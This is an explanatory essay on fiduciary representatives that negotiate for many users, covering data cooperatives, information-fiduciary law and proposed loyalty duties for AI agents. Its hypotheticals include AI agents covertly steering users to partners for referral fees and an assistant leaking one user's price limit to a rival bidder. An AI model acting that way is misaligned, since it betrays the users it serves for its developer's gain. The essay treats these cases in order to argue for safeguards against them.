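# Fiduciary intermediaries that negotiate with AI systems on behalf of many users

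## What it means to be represented by a fiduciary

A fiduciary is a person or organisation that the law requires to act in someone else's interest within a particular task. Lawyers, trustees and company directors are the standard examples. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) traces such duties back to Hammurabi's Code. A fiduciary intermediary deals with an outside party, called the counterparty, on behalf of a group. The people in the group are called its members, even if they never joined anything. Employers and banks are familiar counterparties. Newer ones include companies that train AI models and the AI systems that other companies use to sell and to quote prices.

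Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant every day and also wants a cheaper internet contract. The assistant's developer offers non-negotiable terms that cover what the company may do with her conversations, what the assistant remembers and how much warning she gets before it changes. The internet provider does negotiate, through an AI agent (software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone). The agent quotes her $60 a month. She does not know whether the provider would accept $45, or what her neighbour pays.

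Her position is weaker with the developer than with the internet company. Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that users have no access to a developer's training data or test procedures and cannot check whether the system works in their interest. They can leave, but in Lange's view that does not protect them from harm caused by decisions the company makes for reasons unrelated to their welfare. She has more options with the internet bill, since she could use software of her own to negotiate it. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that already do similar work: Pine AI negotiates bills and cancels services by phone, and Google's "Ask for Me" calls small businesses about prices. Another product, 11x.ai, approaches customers on behalf of sales staff, so software can already act for either the customer or the seller.

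People use representatives partly because negotiating alone often takes more time than it is worth. A user will not spend three hours on a developer's terms to win a change worth $5 to her, and most users never read such contracts. A representative who wins that change for 100,000 users gains them $500,000 in total for the same three hours. The representative may also have legal or bargaining skills that the user lacks. A group also has more bargaining power because a company would notice losing 100,000 customers but not one, although what the group can win also depends on how well each side would do without a deal.

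### The principal-agent problem

A representative has interests of its own, and the members it represents cannot watch everything it does. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law* (Sitkoff, 2014) gives the usual definition, in which one person, the principal, engages another, the agent, to make decisions that affect the principal's welfare and that the principal can only partly observe. "Agent" here means any representative, human or not.

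Sitkoff argues that the obvious remedies are all inadequate. Detailed instructions fail because nobody can foresee every turn a negotiation may take, and a representative with no room for judgement is not worth hiring. Supervision fails because the principal usually lacks the skill to judge the work, which is why they hired someone. Results are also a poor guide, because of what economists call hidden action. If a house does not sell, the owner can seldom tell whether the estate agent was lazy, the price was too high or the market was falling.

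Finally, the way agents are paid can give them too little reason to serve their clients. Suppose an estate agent on a 5% commission could raise the sale price by $1,000 with another $100 worth of effort. The agent would earn only $50 from it and so would not bother, although the owner would have gained $950 after commission. Pay can also reward agents for acting against their clients' interests. Egan, Ge and Tang, in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied American sales of variable annuities, a retirement product on which brokers earn commissions ranging from zero to more than 10%. Brokers earned more for selling worse products, and sales were roughly four times as sensitive to the brokers' financial interests as to the investors'.

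Members of a bargaining group face the same difficulty, and theirs is harder to measure. They see the agreement their representative signs but rarely learn which offers it rejected or what it never asked for.

### Loyalty and care

Fiduciary law leaves the representative free to act and lets the principal challenge the action afterwards. According to Sitkoff, this works by deterrence, because a representative who expects a court to examine a decision has a reason to make it properly.

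The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to put the represented person's interest first and to avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest. For example, a trustee who manages a house for two sisters may not secretly buy it at a price he sets himself. He can buy it if the sisters agree after he has told them everything that matters, but he must still act in good faith and pay a fair price. The duty of care requires the skill and diligence of a prudent person, or of a prudent specialist if the principal hired one. A lawyer who is loyal to her client but misses the filing deadline still breaches this duty. *Understanding the Complex Loyalty of Lawyers* also lists confidentiality, diligence and communication among lawyers' duties, and clients can enforce these duties by suing for damages.

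Courts can make a trustee give up profits as well as compensate for losses. Suppose the trustee secretly makes $50,000 from a deal that costs the sisters $30,000. If he only had to compensate them, he would still be $20,000 ahead. Under disgorgement he hands over the whole $50,000, so he does better to tell them beforehand and ask for a share. The parties also cannot waive all of the trustee's duties by contract. A clause that allows a trustee to act in bad faith has no legal force, even if the beneficiaries clearly agreed to it. This limit is important in a market where people accept contracts with a click.

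A fiduciary relationship can also arise when no one has called it that. American courts have imposed fiduciary duties on investment advisers who presented themselves as expert and trustworthy and whose clients relied on them. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants meet a similar test. This is one version of the proposal to treat companies that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries". But Erickson (2026) notes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty. Under such a duty, a company that takes money from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asked its assistant about small-business loans.

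There is decent evidence that fiduciary duty changes behaviour, at least in finance. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) used differences between American states in whether advisers who sell deferred annuities owe the duty. The duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. It also cut the entry of affected firms by 16%, partly because it raised fixed costs and partly because it made bad advice more expensive to give. Members should therefore expect better but somewhat fewer representatives. However, the quality of a bargain over data or AI terms is much harder for economists and courts to measure than the return on an annuity.

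### Capture and the checks on it

A representative is captured when it drifts towards serving itself, its funder or the counterparty. The plainest form of capture is self-dealing, as when a broker recommends a worse annuity because it pays a better commission, or a director takes a business opportunity that the company could have used.

Dependence on a funder is less obvious, because without the funder the members may have no representative. Walter Merricks sued Mastercard for about £14 billion over card fees on behalf of some 44 million people, effectively every adult in the United Kingdom between 1992 and 2008. Innsworth Capital, a firm that finances lawsuits, spent more than £41 million on the case. After eight years, Merricks expected to lose the next trial and settled for £200 million, although Innsworth wanted to continue.

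The Competition Appeal Tribunal, which had to approve the deal, found it to be in the members' best interests, but a dispute followed over how to divide the money. Innsworth proposed to offer every member an equal share, about £4.50, and to take its return from whatever went unclaimed. Very few people claim a sum that small, so nearly all of the £200 million would have remained, and Innsworth asked for £179 million of it. The tribunal reserved £100 million for the members, enough to pay about £45 to each claimant if 5% of members claimed. It allowed Innsworth about £68 million, including about £22.5 million in profit. These figures appear in the High Court of Justice's *Innsworth Capital v Competition Appeal Tribunal* (2026), a judgment on the funder's challenge to the division.

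Innsworth had begun arbitration against Merricks personally for settling. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, Mastercard promised to cover up to £10 million of what the arbitration might cost him. This raised a possible conflict of interest, because Mastercard was protecting the representative while he accepted its offer. The tribunal examined the issue and concluded that the indemnity did not change its view.

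A representative's closeness to the counterparty can extend to taking illegal payments from it. Between 2009 and 2016 the carmaker Fiat Chrysler made more than $3.5 million in illegal payments to officers of the United Auto Workers, the union that bargained with it. The IRS's *FCA US LLC sentenced in connection with conspiracy to make illegal payments* lists golf, lavish parties, designer shoes and an Italian-made shotgun among the benefits. When the Department of Justice settled with the union, it reported that fifteen union officials and company executives had been convicted. The settlement brought in an independent monitor and gave members a vote on whether to elect their leaders directly. The *Consent Decree* (2021) left the union free to negotiate its contracts without government approval, so the monitor policed honesty but had no say over how good the contracts were.

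After five years, the monitor had become a source of conflict. *The War on the UAW* (Fanger, 2026) describes an investigation of the union's president, Shawn Fain, weeks before an election and after the monitor had objected to the union's call for a ceasefire in Gaza. *The Militants' Victory at the UAW* (Meyerson, 2026) reports that Fain then won by a huge margin. Both writers side with Fain, and the monitor would no doubt give a different account. An election can show that members still trust their leader, but a union has an auditor or monitor because a vote can't establish whether an accusation is true.

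Besides votes and audits, members can rely on exit, disclosure and the courts. Exit is easy when members have somewhere else to go. Sitkoff uses ease of exit to explain why the law is generally stricter with trustees than with company directors: shareholders can quickly sell their shares, while the beneficiary of a family trust often can't leave. Disclosure helps only members who can understand what they read and act on it. Courts helped Merricks's class the most, but only at the end of an expensive case. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, expects that detecting abuse and getting redress would still take time and money when fiduciaries manage people's data.

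### When members want different things

An honest and careful representative can still leave some members worse off. For example, suppose 100 people are negotiating with an AI developer over the use of their data. Offer A gives everyone $10. Offer B gives everyone $2 and limits how the developer uses the data. Sixty members do not care about the limit, and the other 40 each value it at $30.

| | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | All 100 together |
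|---|---|---|---|
| Offer A | $10 | $10 | $1,000 |
| Offer B | $2 | $32 | $1,400 |
| Offer B, with each of the 40 paying $13 to the 60 | $10.67 | $19 | $1,400 |

In a vote, A wins by 60 to 40. The majority are each $8 better off than they would be under B ($480 in total), and the minority are each $22 worse off ($880 in total). The result of a vote depends on how many people prefer each offer, not on how much they prefer it.

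Payments between members can fix this. If each of the 40 pays $13, that raises $520, or $8.67 for each of the 60, and everyone does better under B than under A. Any payment above $12 and below $22 would work, because the majority gains nothing by switching at $12 and the minority gains nothing at $22.

This is harder to do in practice. The 40 receive only $2 each in cash, so each has to pay the other $11 themselves. The representative has to know who they are, and members who expect to be charged for valuing the limit have a reason to deny that they value it. Adding up dollars also gives more weight to people who can afford to pay for what they want. Other methods of combining preferences have their own faults.

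If the representative were paid a commission of 5% of the cash, it would earn $50 from A and $10 from B, which would give it a strong incentive to call the vote quickly.

Fiduciary law requires the representative to be impartial, but it does not determine which offer to choose. Benthall and Shekman explain that an impartial fiduciary may balance members' interests unequally, provided that neither its own interest nor favouritism affects the balance. A representative could probably defend either A or B on those terms, but not a choice of A for the sake of the commission. Duncan notes that, as in financial trusts, conflicts among beneficiaries expose trustees to legal claims, and trustees who worry about being sued make worse decisions.

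### The forms representation takes

The main forms differ in how much control they give members over the choice of representative and over their own departure.

| Form | What it does | Who chooses the representative | How a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | Bargains with an employer over pay and conditions | Members elect officers, directly or through delegates | Resigns, though the union's contract often still covers the job |
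| Cooperative | Runs a shared enterprise, or pools data, under members' ownership | Members elect a board, usually with one vote each | Resigns and withdraws a share or data |
| Data trust | Exercises members' rights over their data | The founders appoint a trustee; members choose which trust to join | Moves the rights to another trust |
| Class action | Sues for everyone with the same complaint | A claimant comes forward and a court approves | Opts out by a deadline; the result usually binds those who do nothing |
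| Consumer body | Campaigns, complains or sues for consumers in general | Its board, subscribers or a government | Cancels a subscription, if there is one |
| AI agent | Buys or bargains for one user | The user picks a product; its developer decides how it works | Switches product, often losing stored history |

The newer forms exist partly as proposals. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines the data trust as a fiduciary arrangement in which people give control over their data to a trustee who must use it in their interest. The originators of the idea wanted many trusts with different terms, so that dissatisfied members could move. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) presents a plan by Divya Siddarth and colleagues in which cooperatives that pool data would negotiate with companies as fiduciaries, much as a financial adviser or accountant acts for a client. Data unions,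 which form chiefly to bargain over members' data, were less developed when Duncan surveyed them. They were mostly advocacy groups that nobody yet recognised as entitled to bargain.

Being able to leave matters most when people never chose to join. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies that would give or refuse consent to data use on behalf of many users, and it therefore includes a way for individuals to opt out. But a person who opts out of an assembly or a class action is back to dealing with the company alone, which is the problem that collective representation was meant to solve.

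### Representatives and go-betweens

A representative takes one side, while a go-between moves between the sides. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) illustrates the difference with a lawyer and a matchmaker. A mediator is a go-between who tries to be neutral.

A representative, a mediator and a go-between differ in how they can use a secret. Suppose the woman with the internet bill would pay up to $55 a month and the provider would accept $45. Her representative must keep the $55 secret and push the price towards $45. A mediator who learns both numbers can tell the parties that a deal is possible and may suggest $50, but has no duty to get either of them the better price. A go-between that earns a fee on every completed deal has little reason to care where the price falls in that range.

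Kapoor and colleagues regard today's big online platforms as intermediaries that serve their own interests, and expect the AI agents those companies supply to do the same by default. A marketplace's shopping assistant would appear to represent the customer while favouring the marketplace's own products or its advertisers. Kapoor and colleagues would prefer agents that users control and that act only for those users. They concede that nobody has solved how to keep an AI agent loyal, and that a company that starts out building agents for users could later change course.

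A fiduciary's duties carry over to software fairly easily. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) takes five from the law of agency and turns them into events a researcher can look for in the record of a negotiation. The AI agent must never commit the user to terms worse than the user's limit, exceed the authority the user gave it, reveal the user's secrets or make false factual claims on the user's behalf, and it must pursue the available remedies when the other side stonewalls. The share of negotiations that end in a deal doesn't measure whether the agent meets these duties, since an agent could close every negotiation by giving in.

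Enforcement carries over less well to AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews work by legal scholars who find it hard to establish what an AI agent knew, what it should have disclosed, and how far its authority extended. On Sitkoff's account, fiduciary duties work through the threat of having to pay, but that threat can't deter software with no money to lose. Erickson proposes holding the companies that design and deploy the agents to the fiduciary standard.

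## Information fiduciaries: placing a duty of loyalty on the AI company itself

Erickson's proposal adapts an older idea about internet companies. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, has argued for more than a decade that a company that collects people's data should owe them some of the duties that a doctor owes patients or a lawyer owes clients. He calls such a company an information fiduciary. If the idea worked, users would have less need for a separate representative, because the company itself would already have to respect their interests.

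### Balkin's argument

*Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2016) begins with doctors and lawyers, who present a principal-agent problem and encourage their clients to confide in them. The law therefore forbids a doctor to sell a patient's secrets to the patient's employer, although a stranger who overheard the same facts on a train could usually repeat them.

Balkin then argues that many online companies are in a similar position because they keep their operations secret and ask for users' trust, while users can neither understand nor monitor what will happen to their information. He concludes that these companies should owe duties too, but more limited ones than an accountant's, depending on the business and the kind of trust it invites. Balkin (2014) says in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* that a company's size does not determine whether it is an information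 fiduciary.

*Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* (Balkin, 2018) sets out three duties: care, confidentiality and loyalty. Care and confidentiality require a company to secure users' data and share it only with others who accept the same obligations. Loyalty forbids the company to enrich itself at its users' expense. At a minimum, it may not win their trust in order to betray it, as a con artist does. It also may not manipulate them, which for Balkin means preying on their emotional weaknesses or ignorance for its own benefit and leaving them worse off.

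Balkin applies these duties to the Cambridge Analytica scandal. About 300,000 people logged in to a personality quiz with their Facebook accounts, and the data scientist who ran it also collected data on their friends, an estimated 87 million people, for a political consulting firm that wanted to target advertisements. Balkin argues that Facebook breached all three duties because it did not vet or audit its partners properly, gave data to people who owed users nothing, and let them manipulate users for profit.

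The duties would apply regardless of the terms of service. Balkin contrasts this with the European Union's data protection law, which relies heavily on consent. He thinks users cannot give meaningful consent, because data that look harmless become revealing when combined. The quiz-takers' friends had no chance to consent.

The analogy also serves a purpose in American constitutional law. A company might claim that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives it a right to disclose what it knows about people. A lawyer generally has no such right to disclose a client's secrets, and Balkin wants courts to treat data companies the same way.

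### Khan and Pozen's objections

The main critique is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by the legal scholars Khan and Pozen. They agree that the law should do something about the big platforms, but when Pozen announced the article in *Balkanization on Balkinization* (2019), he called Balkin's proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair".

Their best-known objection is that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for profits. Pozen told Fitch in a 2020 interview that online addiction, exposure and discord were all potential "cash cows" for shareholders. If the company owed users loyalty as well, its directors might have to breach one duty to honour the other. If the law instead weakened the duty to users until it no longer threatened profits, that duty would achieve little.

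Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, replies that his model is fully consistent with managers' duties to shareholders. He may have changed his mind, since Khan and Pozen had reported, after talking to him, that he assumed the law would have to curtail those duties. Tuch, a corporate law scholar, gives the detailed defence in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021). He points out that Balkin's duties would fall on the company, while the existing duties fall on its directors. Directors have to seek profit within the law, and the courts of Delaware, whose law governs most of these companies, treat knowingly breaking the law for profit as misconduct. So if a statute required Facebook to be loyal to users, its directors would have to comply. Goldman Sachs and BlackRock already often act as fiduciaries for customers while their directors serve shareholders.

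Tuch is right about the law, but his answer works only to the extent that the duty is clear. Suppose a statute forbids "exploiting users' weaknesses", and Facebook's lawyers advise that a notification that keeps teenagers awake until 1 a.m. is probably legal. The directors can then choose the profitable option without breaking any law. Pozen predicted that shareholders' interests would keep prevailing unless a reform left directors no legal choice. A ban on notifications to teenagers after 10 p.m. would do that, while a general duty of loyalty would do it only after courts had decided enough cases to clarify it.

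Khan and Pozen also doubt that an advertising business can be loyal to the people whose attention it sells. In *Symposium*, a summary of their argument, they note that a doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook does not need it to connect people. Facebook chose to require the data in exchange for its service. As long as advertisers are its only paying customers, it has little economic reason to put users first.

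Balkin had conceded in 2018 that targeted advertising creates "a perpetual conflict of interest". He opposed banning it and proposed limiting how companies profit from users, as the law already does with other fiduciaries. By 2020 he said that the fiduciary model would transform existing business models. Tuch adds that the law often imposes a fiduciary duty because the temptation to cheat is strong. If companies cannot meet the standard today, they would have to change, which Khan and Pozen might welcome.

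Evidence from finance supports Tuch, since Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi found that fiduciary duty improved customers' returns in a commission-based business. But a broker has a conflict when he recommends a product, whereas an advertising platform has one the whole time someone is using it. An advertising company could be loyal, but it would probably earn less than a disloyal one. Subscriptions reduce the conflict but don't end it, because a company can charge users and still exploit their data. Balkin's 2020 version of the proposal also covers paid services.

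The last major objection is political. Khan and Pozen think the harm comes mostly from the platforms' market dominance and business model, and fear that a fiduciary law would make politicians complacent about both. They have some grounds for suspicion, because Mark Zuckerberg expressed interest in the idea and a 2016 version by Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain would have exempted companies that accepted the duty from many state privacy laws. Pozen would rather treat big platforms as public infrastructure and data collection as pollution, with taxes on it and liability for "spills".

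Balkin replies that privacy law and competition law solve different problems, since breaking up Facebook could leave a dozen companies that each exploit their users. In 2020 he proposed that platforms keep their legal immunity for what users post only if they accept fiduciary duties, let other applications connect to them, and let regulators inspect their algorithms. This shows that a fiduciary duty is compatible with structural reform, but Khan and Pozen were predicting what legislators would do. Nobody can test that prediction until a legislature adopts the duty.

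Pozen also rejects the constitutional argument, because the Supreme Court has since denied that professionals' speech is a separate category under the First Amendment. The claim that corporate law makes the proposal impossible looks wrong, but the worry remains that a vague duty would change little. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* likewise treats Tuch's answer as partial and lists vagueness and scale among the open criticisms.

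### Turning loyalty into law

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022), privacy scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog try to make the duty more specific. They want it to prevent opportunism, in which companies serve themselves at the expense of people who trusted them with data. The duty would arise when a company invites trust and people who are vulnerable to the company give it. Lawmakers could then add specific rules, including presumptions that certain practices are disloyal unless the company proves otherwise. Such a presumption would help with the late-night notification, because the company would have to justify sending it.

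Legislators have proposed versions of the idea. In December 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced the Data Care Act, which would have made online service providers fiduciaries for their users. The New York Privacy Act followed in 2019. Both were still proposals when Tuch wrote in 2021. As of 2019, no court had found a company to be an information fiduciary under judge-made law, according to the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*.

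### The duty applied to AI agents

Social media companies mostly influence what users see. An AI agent can also spend a user's money, so a disloyal one can do more direct damage. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop AI agents and companies that offer them to the public.

Genasci Smith and colleagues explain why agency law, which makes human agents loyal to the people who hire them, probably does not already impose a duty of loyalty on AI companies. The software cannot be the agent, because the law treats it as a tool of the person using it. The developer is unlikely to count as the agent either, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and someone who asks an assistant to book a hotel does not control the company that built it. So the brief uses agency law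 as a template and asks Congress or regulators to impose the duty.

It would include at least four obligations:

- The company must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- It must not let the agent steer users towards its own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- It may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to something else. Advertising and model training both need that consent.
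- It must get the user's explicit approval before the agent takes certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

An agent might book a $180 hotel room because the hotel pays its developer $20, even though an equally good room nearby costs $150. Disclosing the $20 would satisfy the first obligation but not the second, because the user would still pay $30 too much. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure alone is inadequate, partly because users often don't see the options an agent rejected. The third obligation is stricter than Balkin's model, which lets companies use data for targeted advertising by default.

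The duty would apply only to tasks the agent performs with authority a user has delegated. This limit follows a 1974 American law on employee benefits, under which an organisation is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The brief proposes starting with health care and finance, where companies already balance duties to clients against duties to shareholders.

This limit makes the proposal easier to enforce but leaves out many cases. A user who asks a chatbot which small-business loan to take and then applies for it herself may have delegated nothing. Erickson would cover her because, in his view, the duty comes from designing software that presents itself as an attentive adviser. The gap matters because many people will presumably ask AI for advice long before they let it sign a loan agreement.

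Genasci Smith and colleagues do not expect private lawsuits to enforce the duty well, even if Congress gives users a right to sue. The traveller with the $180 room lost only $30 and will probably never learn about the cheaper one. Across a million bookings, though, travellers lose $30 million and the developer earns $20 million. A class action could combine the claims, but somebody would first have to discover the steering.

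They therefore want public oversight as well. Agents would carry verifiable credentials showing who controls them and what the user has authorised, and companies would report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. A draft bill, the AI AGENT Act, includes some of these measures, including a registry of agent providers. The FTC's cases against AI companies in 2024 mostly concerned false advertising. An agent that quietly favours its developer's partners would raise a different issue, and the brief does not say how the agency would treat it.

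### When helping one user costs another

A lawyer can turn away a client whose interests clash with those of an existing one, but an AI company with 100 million users cannot realistically do that, since some of its users will be competing for the same flats and jobs.

Suppose two users want the same flat, and each tells the same company's assistant the most they would pay. The first would pay $310,000 and the second $300,000. If the assistant tells the first user that the second will stop at $300,000, it helps one by betraying the other. To be loyal to both, it must keep both limits secret and bid as well as it can for each, though it can't get the best result for both because only one can have the flat. Tuch notes that large financial firms often owe duties to clients with competing interests, so the problem is familiar, though it persists.

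Sharing information can also help users as a group. If an agent gets one customer's internet bill down from $60 to $45 a month, the developer learns that the provider will accept $45 and could use this to save 999 other customers $15 a month each, or about $180,000 a year in total. The first customer loses nothing unless the provider withdraws the $45 price. Yet Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that a lawyer who uses one client's information to benefit another breaches the duty of loyalty even if the first client suffers no harm. They want the same principle to govern agents, which means the developer would need the first customer's informed consent.

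This is awkward for collective bargaining, because a good union negotiator pools this kind of knowledge. A duty owed separately to each user protects her secrets but can prevent the company from using what it learns from her to help other users. Users could agree to pooling when they sign up, though Balkin's doubts about consent apply to that agreement too. Joining a group in order to bargain is better evidence of consent than ticking a box while installing an app.

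For features that affect everyone, Richards and Hartzog suggest that a company should serve the interests of a reasonable user rather than try to satisfy every individual, as The Regulatory Review's *With Great Power Comes Great Loyalty* reports. This can work for many settings, but it doesn't help with the flat, where both bidders are reasonable, and it can harm users in the minority. Suppose 95 of every 100 users want an assistant to remember their conversations, while the other five share a computer with someone they fear. A reasonable-user standard might turn memory on by default, even if the five stand to lose far more than the 95 gain. The company could easily ask each user at the start.

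The company also benefits from memory, since users are less likely to leave an assistant that remembers them. Because memory serves the majority of users too, a court would struggle to tell whether the company chose it for their sake or its own.

### Negotiating with one's own fiduciary

A fiduciary can bargain with the person it serves, as the trustee who openly buys the sisters' house does, but only if that person understands the deal. Khan and Pozen cite surveys in which more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits, so those users can hardly be said to have approved the terms.

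Under the Stanford proposal, a company could be a fiduciary when its agent books a hotel and an ordinary seller when it sets the price of a subscription. The proposal would not require it to charge $15 a month instead of $20. Balkin's version goes further in one respect, because a company could not use its terms to escape the ban on betraying and manipulating users. But a company could obey that ban and still offer a poor deal, provided it was honest about the deal.

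The conflict is clearest when a user asks the company's own assistant for help against the company, for example to judge whether a rival's subscription is better value or to negotiate a refund. The Stanford rules would stop the assistant from steering her towards its developer's product to her detriment. Erickson would have it disclose the conflict (Grok, for example, might remind someone asking about Elon Musk that Musk owns it) or decline to answer if the conflict is serious enough. Declining is honest, but she would still need a representative from outside the company to argue for a lower price, longer notice of changes or better terms on training.

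## Data cooperatives and the European law on data intermediaries

A data cooperative is one such outside representative. Its members own it and pool their data in it. Because it has no outside shareholders, it can owe members a duty of loyalty without the conflict Khan and Pozen saw at Facebook. But it still has to find members, pay its bills and get the data.

### How a data cooperative works

In *Data Cooperatives*, the MIT researchers Hardjono and Pentland (2019) proposed an early design that includes a fiduciary duty. Their model was the credit union, a non-profit bank owned by its customers. Almost 100 million Americans belonged to one at the time. They proposed that credit unions look after members' data as well as their money, and thought this could spread quickly because most credit unions already ran on shared software.

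A person joins by accepting the cooperative's rules and opening a personal data store, which holds copies of her data. She can upload files herself or run software that copies data from her devices automatically. She can keep the store at the cooperative or on another server, and can delete data or suspend access to it. Members elect the cooperative's leaders, who must follow bylaws on who may use the data. The cooperative has a fiduciary duty first to its members.

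Suppose a city offers a cooperative of 500 delivery drivers $10,000 for data on their trips to help it plan loading bays. The members could vote on the offer, but under this design each driver must also agree to the analysis of her own data, so a driver who is outvoted can still withhold her records. The cooperative has to explain to her in plain language what the analysis does and how she would benefit. But requiring individual consent makes the cooperative a less reliable seller. If the city needs at least 400 drivers and 150 refuse, the deal fails and the other 350 get nothing.

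If exactly 400 drivers take part and the cooperative's costs come to $4,000, there is $6,000 to share, or $15 each if it is split equally. Suppose half of them drive full time and recorded 2,000 trips each, and the other half drive part time and recorded 100 each. Paying by the trip would give each full-time driver $28.57 and each part-time driver $1.43. Both rules seem fair enough, but the two groups will presumably disagree about which to adopt.

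Hardjono and Pentland would avoid some of this argument, because they say the goal is to analyse data for the members' benefit rather than to "monetize" it. Drivers could compare what they earn on similar routes, and passengers could check whether people elsewhere in the city pay less for the same distance. If a cooperative found that many members were neglecting their health, it could negotiate a group discount with gyms or clinics.

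The design also limits what outsiders receive. The buyer sends the cooperative an algorithm instead of getting a copy of the data. The cooperative vets the algorithm, runs it where the data are stored, and normally returns only an aggregate answer. The city would learn how many deliveries each street receives per hour, but not where any particular driver went. A member can also ask for an answer about herself. If she wants a car loan, the cooperative could analyse five years of her income and spending and send the lender a signed statement, which would expire quickly and be valid only for that loan.

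Keeping the data in place makes it easier for a member to leave. A credit union can give a departing customer her money back, but a data cooperative can't retrieve records that a buyer has already copied. However, the arrangement works better for a city that wants statistics than for an AI developer that wants the text, images or speech itself. Small cooperatives would probably rent their computing from other companies, so Hardjono and Pentland want contracts that forbid those companies and their subcontractors from looking at or copying the data. Members would have to rely on the cooperative to enforce those contracts, which is a principal-agent problem.

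### Driver's Seat and MIDATA

Driver's Seat is an American cooperative owned by ride-hail and delivery drivers. According to the DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*, a profile by a philanthropic funder, it dates from 2019 and built an app that collects drivers' data. The app uses the data to advise drivers on how to earn more, and the cooperative sells the data to local and state governments for planning, policymaking and enforcement. The Mozilla Foundation's *Gig workers find solidarity through data*, a profile of the cooperative as one of the foundation's grant winners, explains that it appeals because platforms such as Uber know where and when people travel and what they pay, while drivers have to earn a living with only fragments of that information.

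Driver's Seat therefore mainly offered its members information, and did not bargain with Uber over pay. The information could still be valuable. A driver who learns that drivers earn $4 an hour less at the airport than in the city centre can change where she works without anyone's permission. But the information loses value as more members act on it, because the extra drivers in the centre will compete for the same passengers.

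Selling data for enforcement could also create a conflict of interest between the cooperative and its members. A city might use trip records to check that a platform pays the legal minimum, which would help drivers, or to fine drivers who stop in bus lanes. A loyal cooperative would have to prohibit the use of the data for such fines in the contract, or sell only aggregate data.

It is unclear how many drivers joined Driver's Seat, how much governments paid for the data and whether the cooperative is still operating. Driver's Seat shows that drivers can set up such a cooperative with help from philanthropic funders, but it is much weaker evidence that one can support itself.

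MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative for health data, was still active in spring 2026. MIDATA's *My Data* describes two levels of participation. Anyone with an account can store encrypted health data and choose which research projects may use it. Only those who also join the cooperative can vote at its general assembly and have a say over the rules. In a New York Times article that MIDATA quotes, Zoë Hitzig adds that members elect an ethics board to review researchers' requests. The board is useful because most patients are poorly placed to judge whether a proposed study is sound.

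In her article about AI, Hitzig cited MIDATA as an example of how to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests, so that AI companies could not use the data to manipulate them. But MIDATA deals mainly with medical researchers, who are much friendlier counterparties than a company that makes money from users' attention.

MIDATA reinvests any net profit in its services instead of sharing it out. It compares giving data to giving blood and argues that cooperatives like it work best without financial incentives. Its members can use health apps and contribute to research. One of the apps, SERO, won a prize from the Swiss medical association in 2024 and another award for 2025. These awards suggest that the app is good, but they aren't evidence of how well MIDATA negotiates with researchers. Its membership and income are also unclear.

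The model relies on people donating data as they donate blood, which probably limits how far it can spread. Many people will help medical research without pay, but few would donate their browsing history to advertisers.

### Why investor-owned intermediaries are larger

Most organisations that collect and sell data on people's behalf are ordinary companies. *Data Intermediaries*, an article platform.coop published when ChatGPT was new, reports that Gener8 had 600,000 members and Swash 320,000, both dealing in browsing data. DIMO, which handles vehicle data, and Unbanx, which handles banking data, had close to 10,000 members each. The article gives no figures for cooperatives but describes them as far fewer and significantly smaller, and platform.coop had no reason to understate their size because it campaigns for them.

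The companies grew with venture capital. Suppose it costs $10 in advertising and bonuses to recruit each user. A cooperative whose 1,000 founding members pay $20 each has $20,000, enough to recruit 2,000 more people. A company that raises $5 million from investors can recruit 500,000. Buyers will be more interested in the larger pool, and the sales will pay for more recruitment. The cooperative can't easily raise the same sum, because investors would want a share of the profits and control that belong to its members.

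Those investors expect to profit when the company is sold or listed on the stock market. Suppose it sells data for $12 per user per year and spends $4 per user on running costs. It could pay each user up to $8 a year, but with 500,000 users, each dollar per user it keeps adds $500,000 to its annual profit and raises the price a buyer would pay for the company. The buyer might be the kind of advertising company that users joined to escape, and users would have no vote on the sale.

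platform.coop concludes that such a company will "inevitably exploit" its members. This goes too far. A company that pays $3 may lose users to one that pays $6, and $6 from a company is better than nothing from a cooperative too small to interest buyers. Cooperatives' managers can serve themselves too, as officers of the United Auto Workers did. The advantage of a cooperative is that its members can replace the managers and refuse to sell.

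### The Data Governance Act

The European Union's Data Governance Act of 2022 puts cooperatives and investor-owned companies under the same rules. It covers "data intermediation services", which connect people or firms that have data with others that want to use it. The Act defines a data cooperative as an organisation of individuals, sole traders or small and medium-sized firms. The cooperative's main objectives must be to help members exercise their rights over data, let them discuss which uses would best serve their interests, and negotiate terms for them before they agree to anything.

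This gives cooperatives recognition that most data unions lacked when Duncan surveyed them, but little power. Members still have to consent to the use of their personal data, and the Act does not oblige any company to negotiate with a cooperative.

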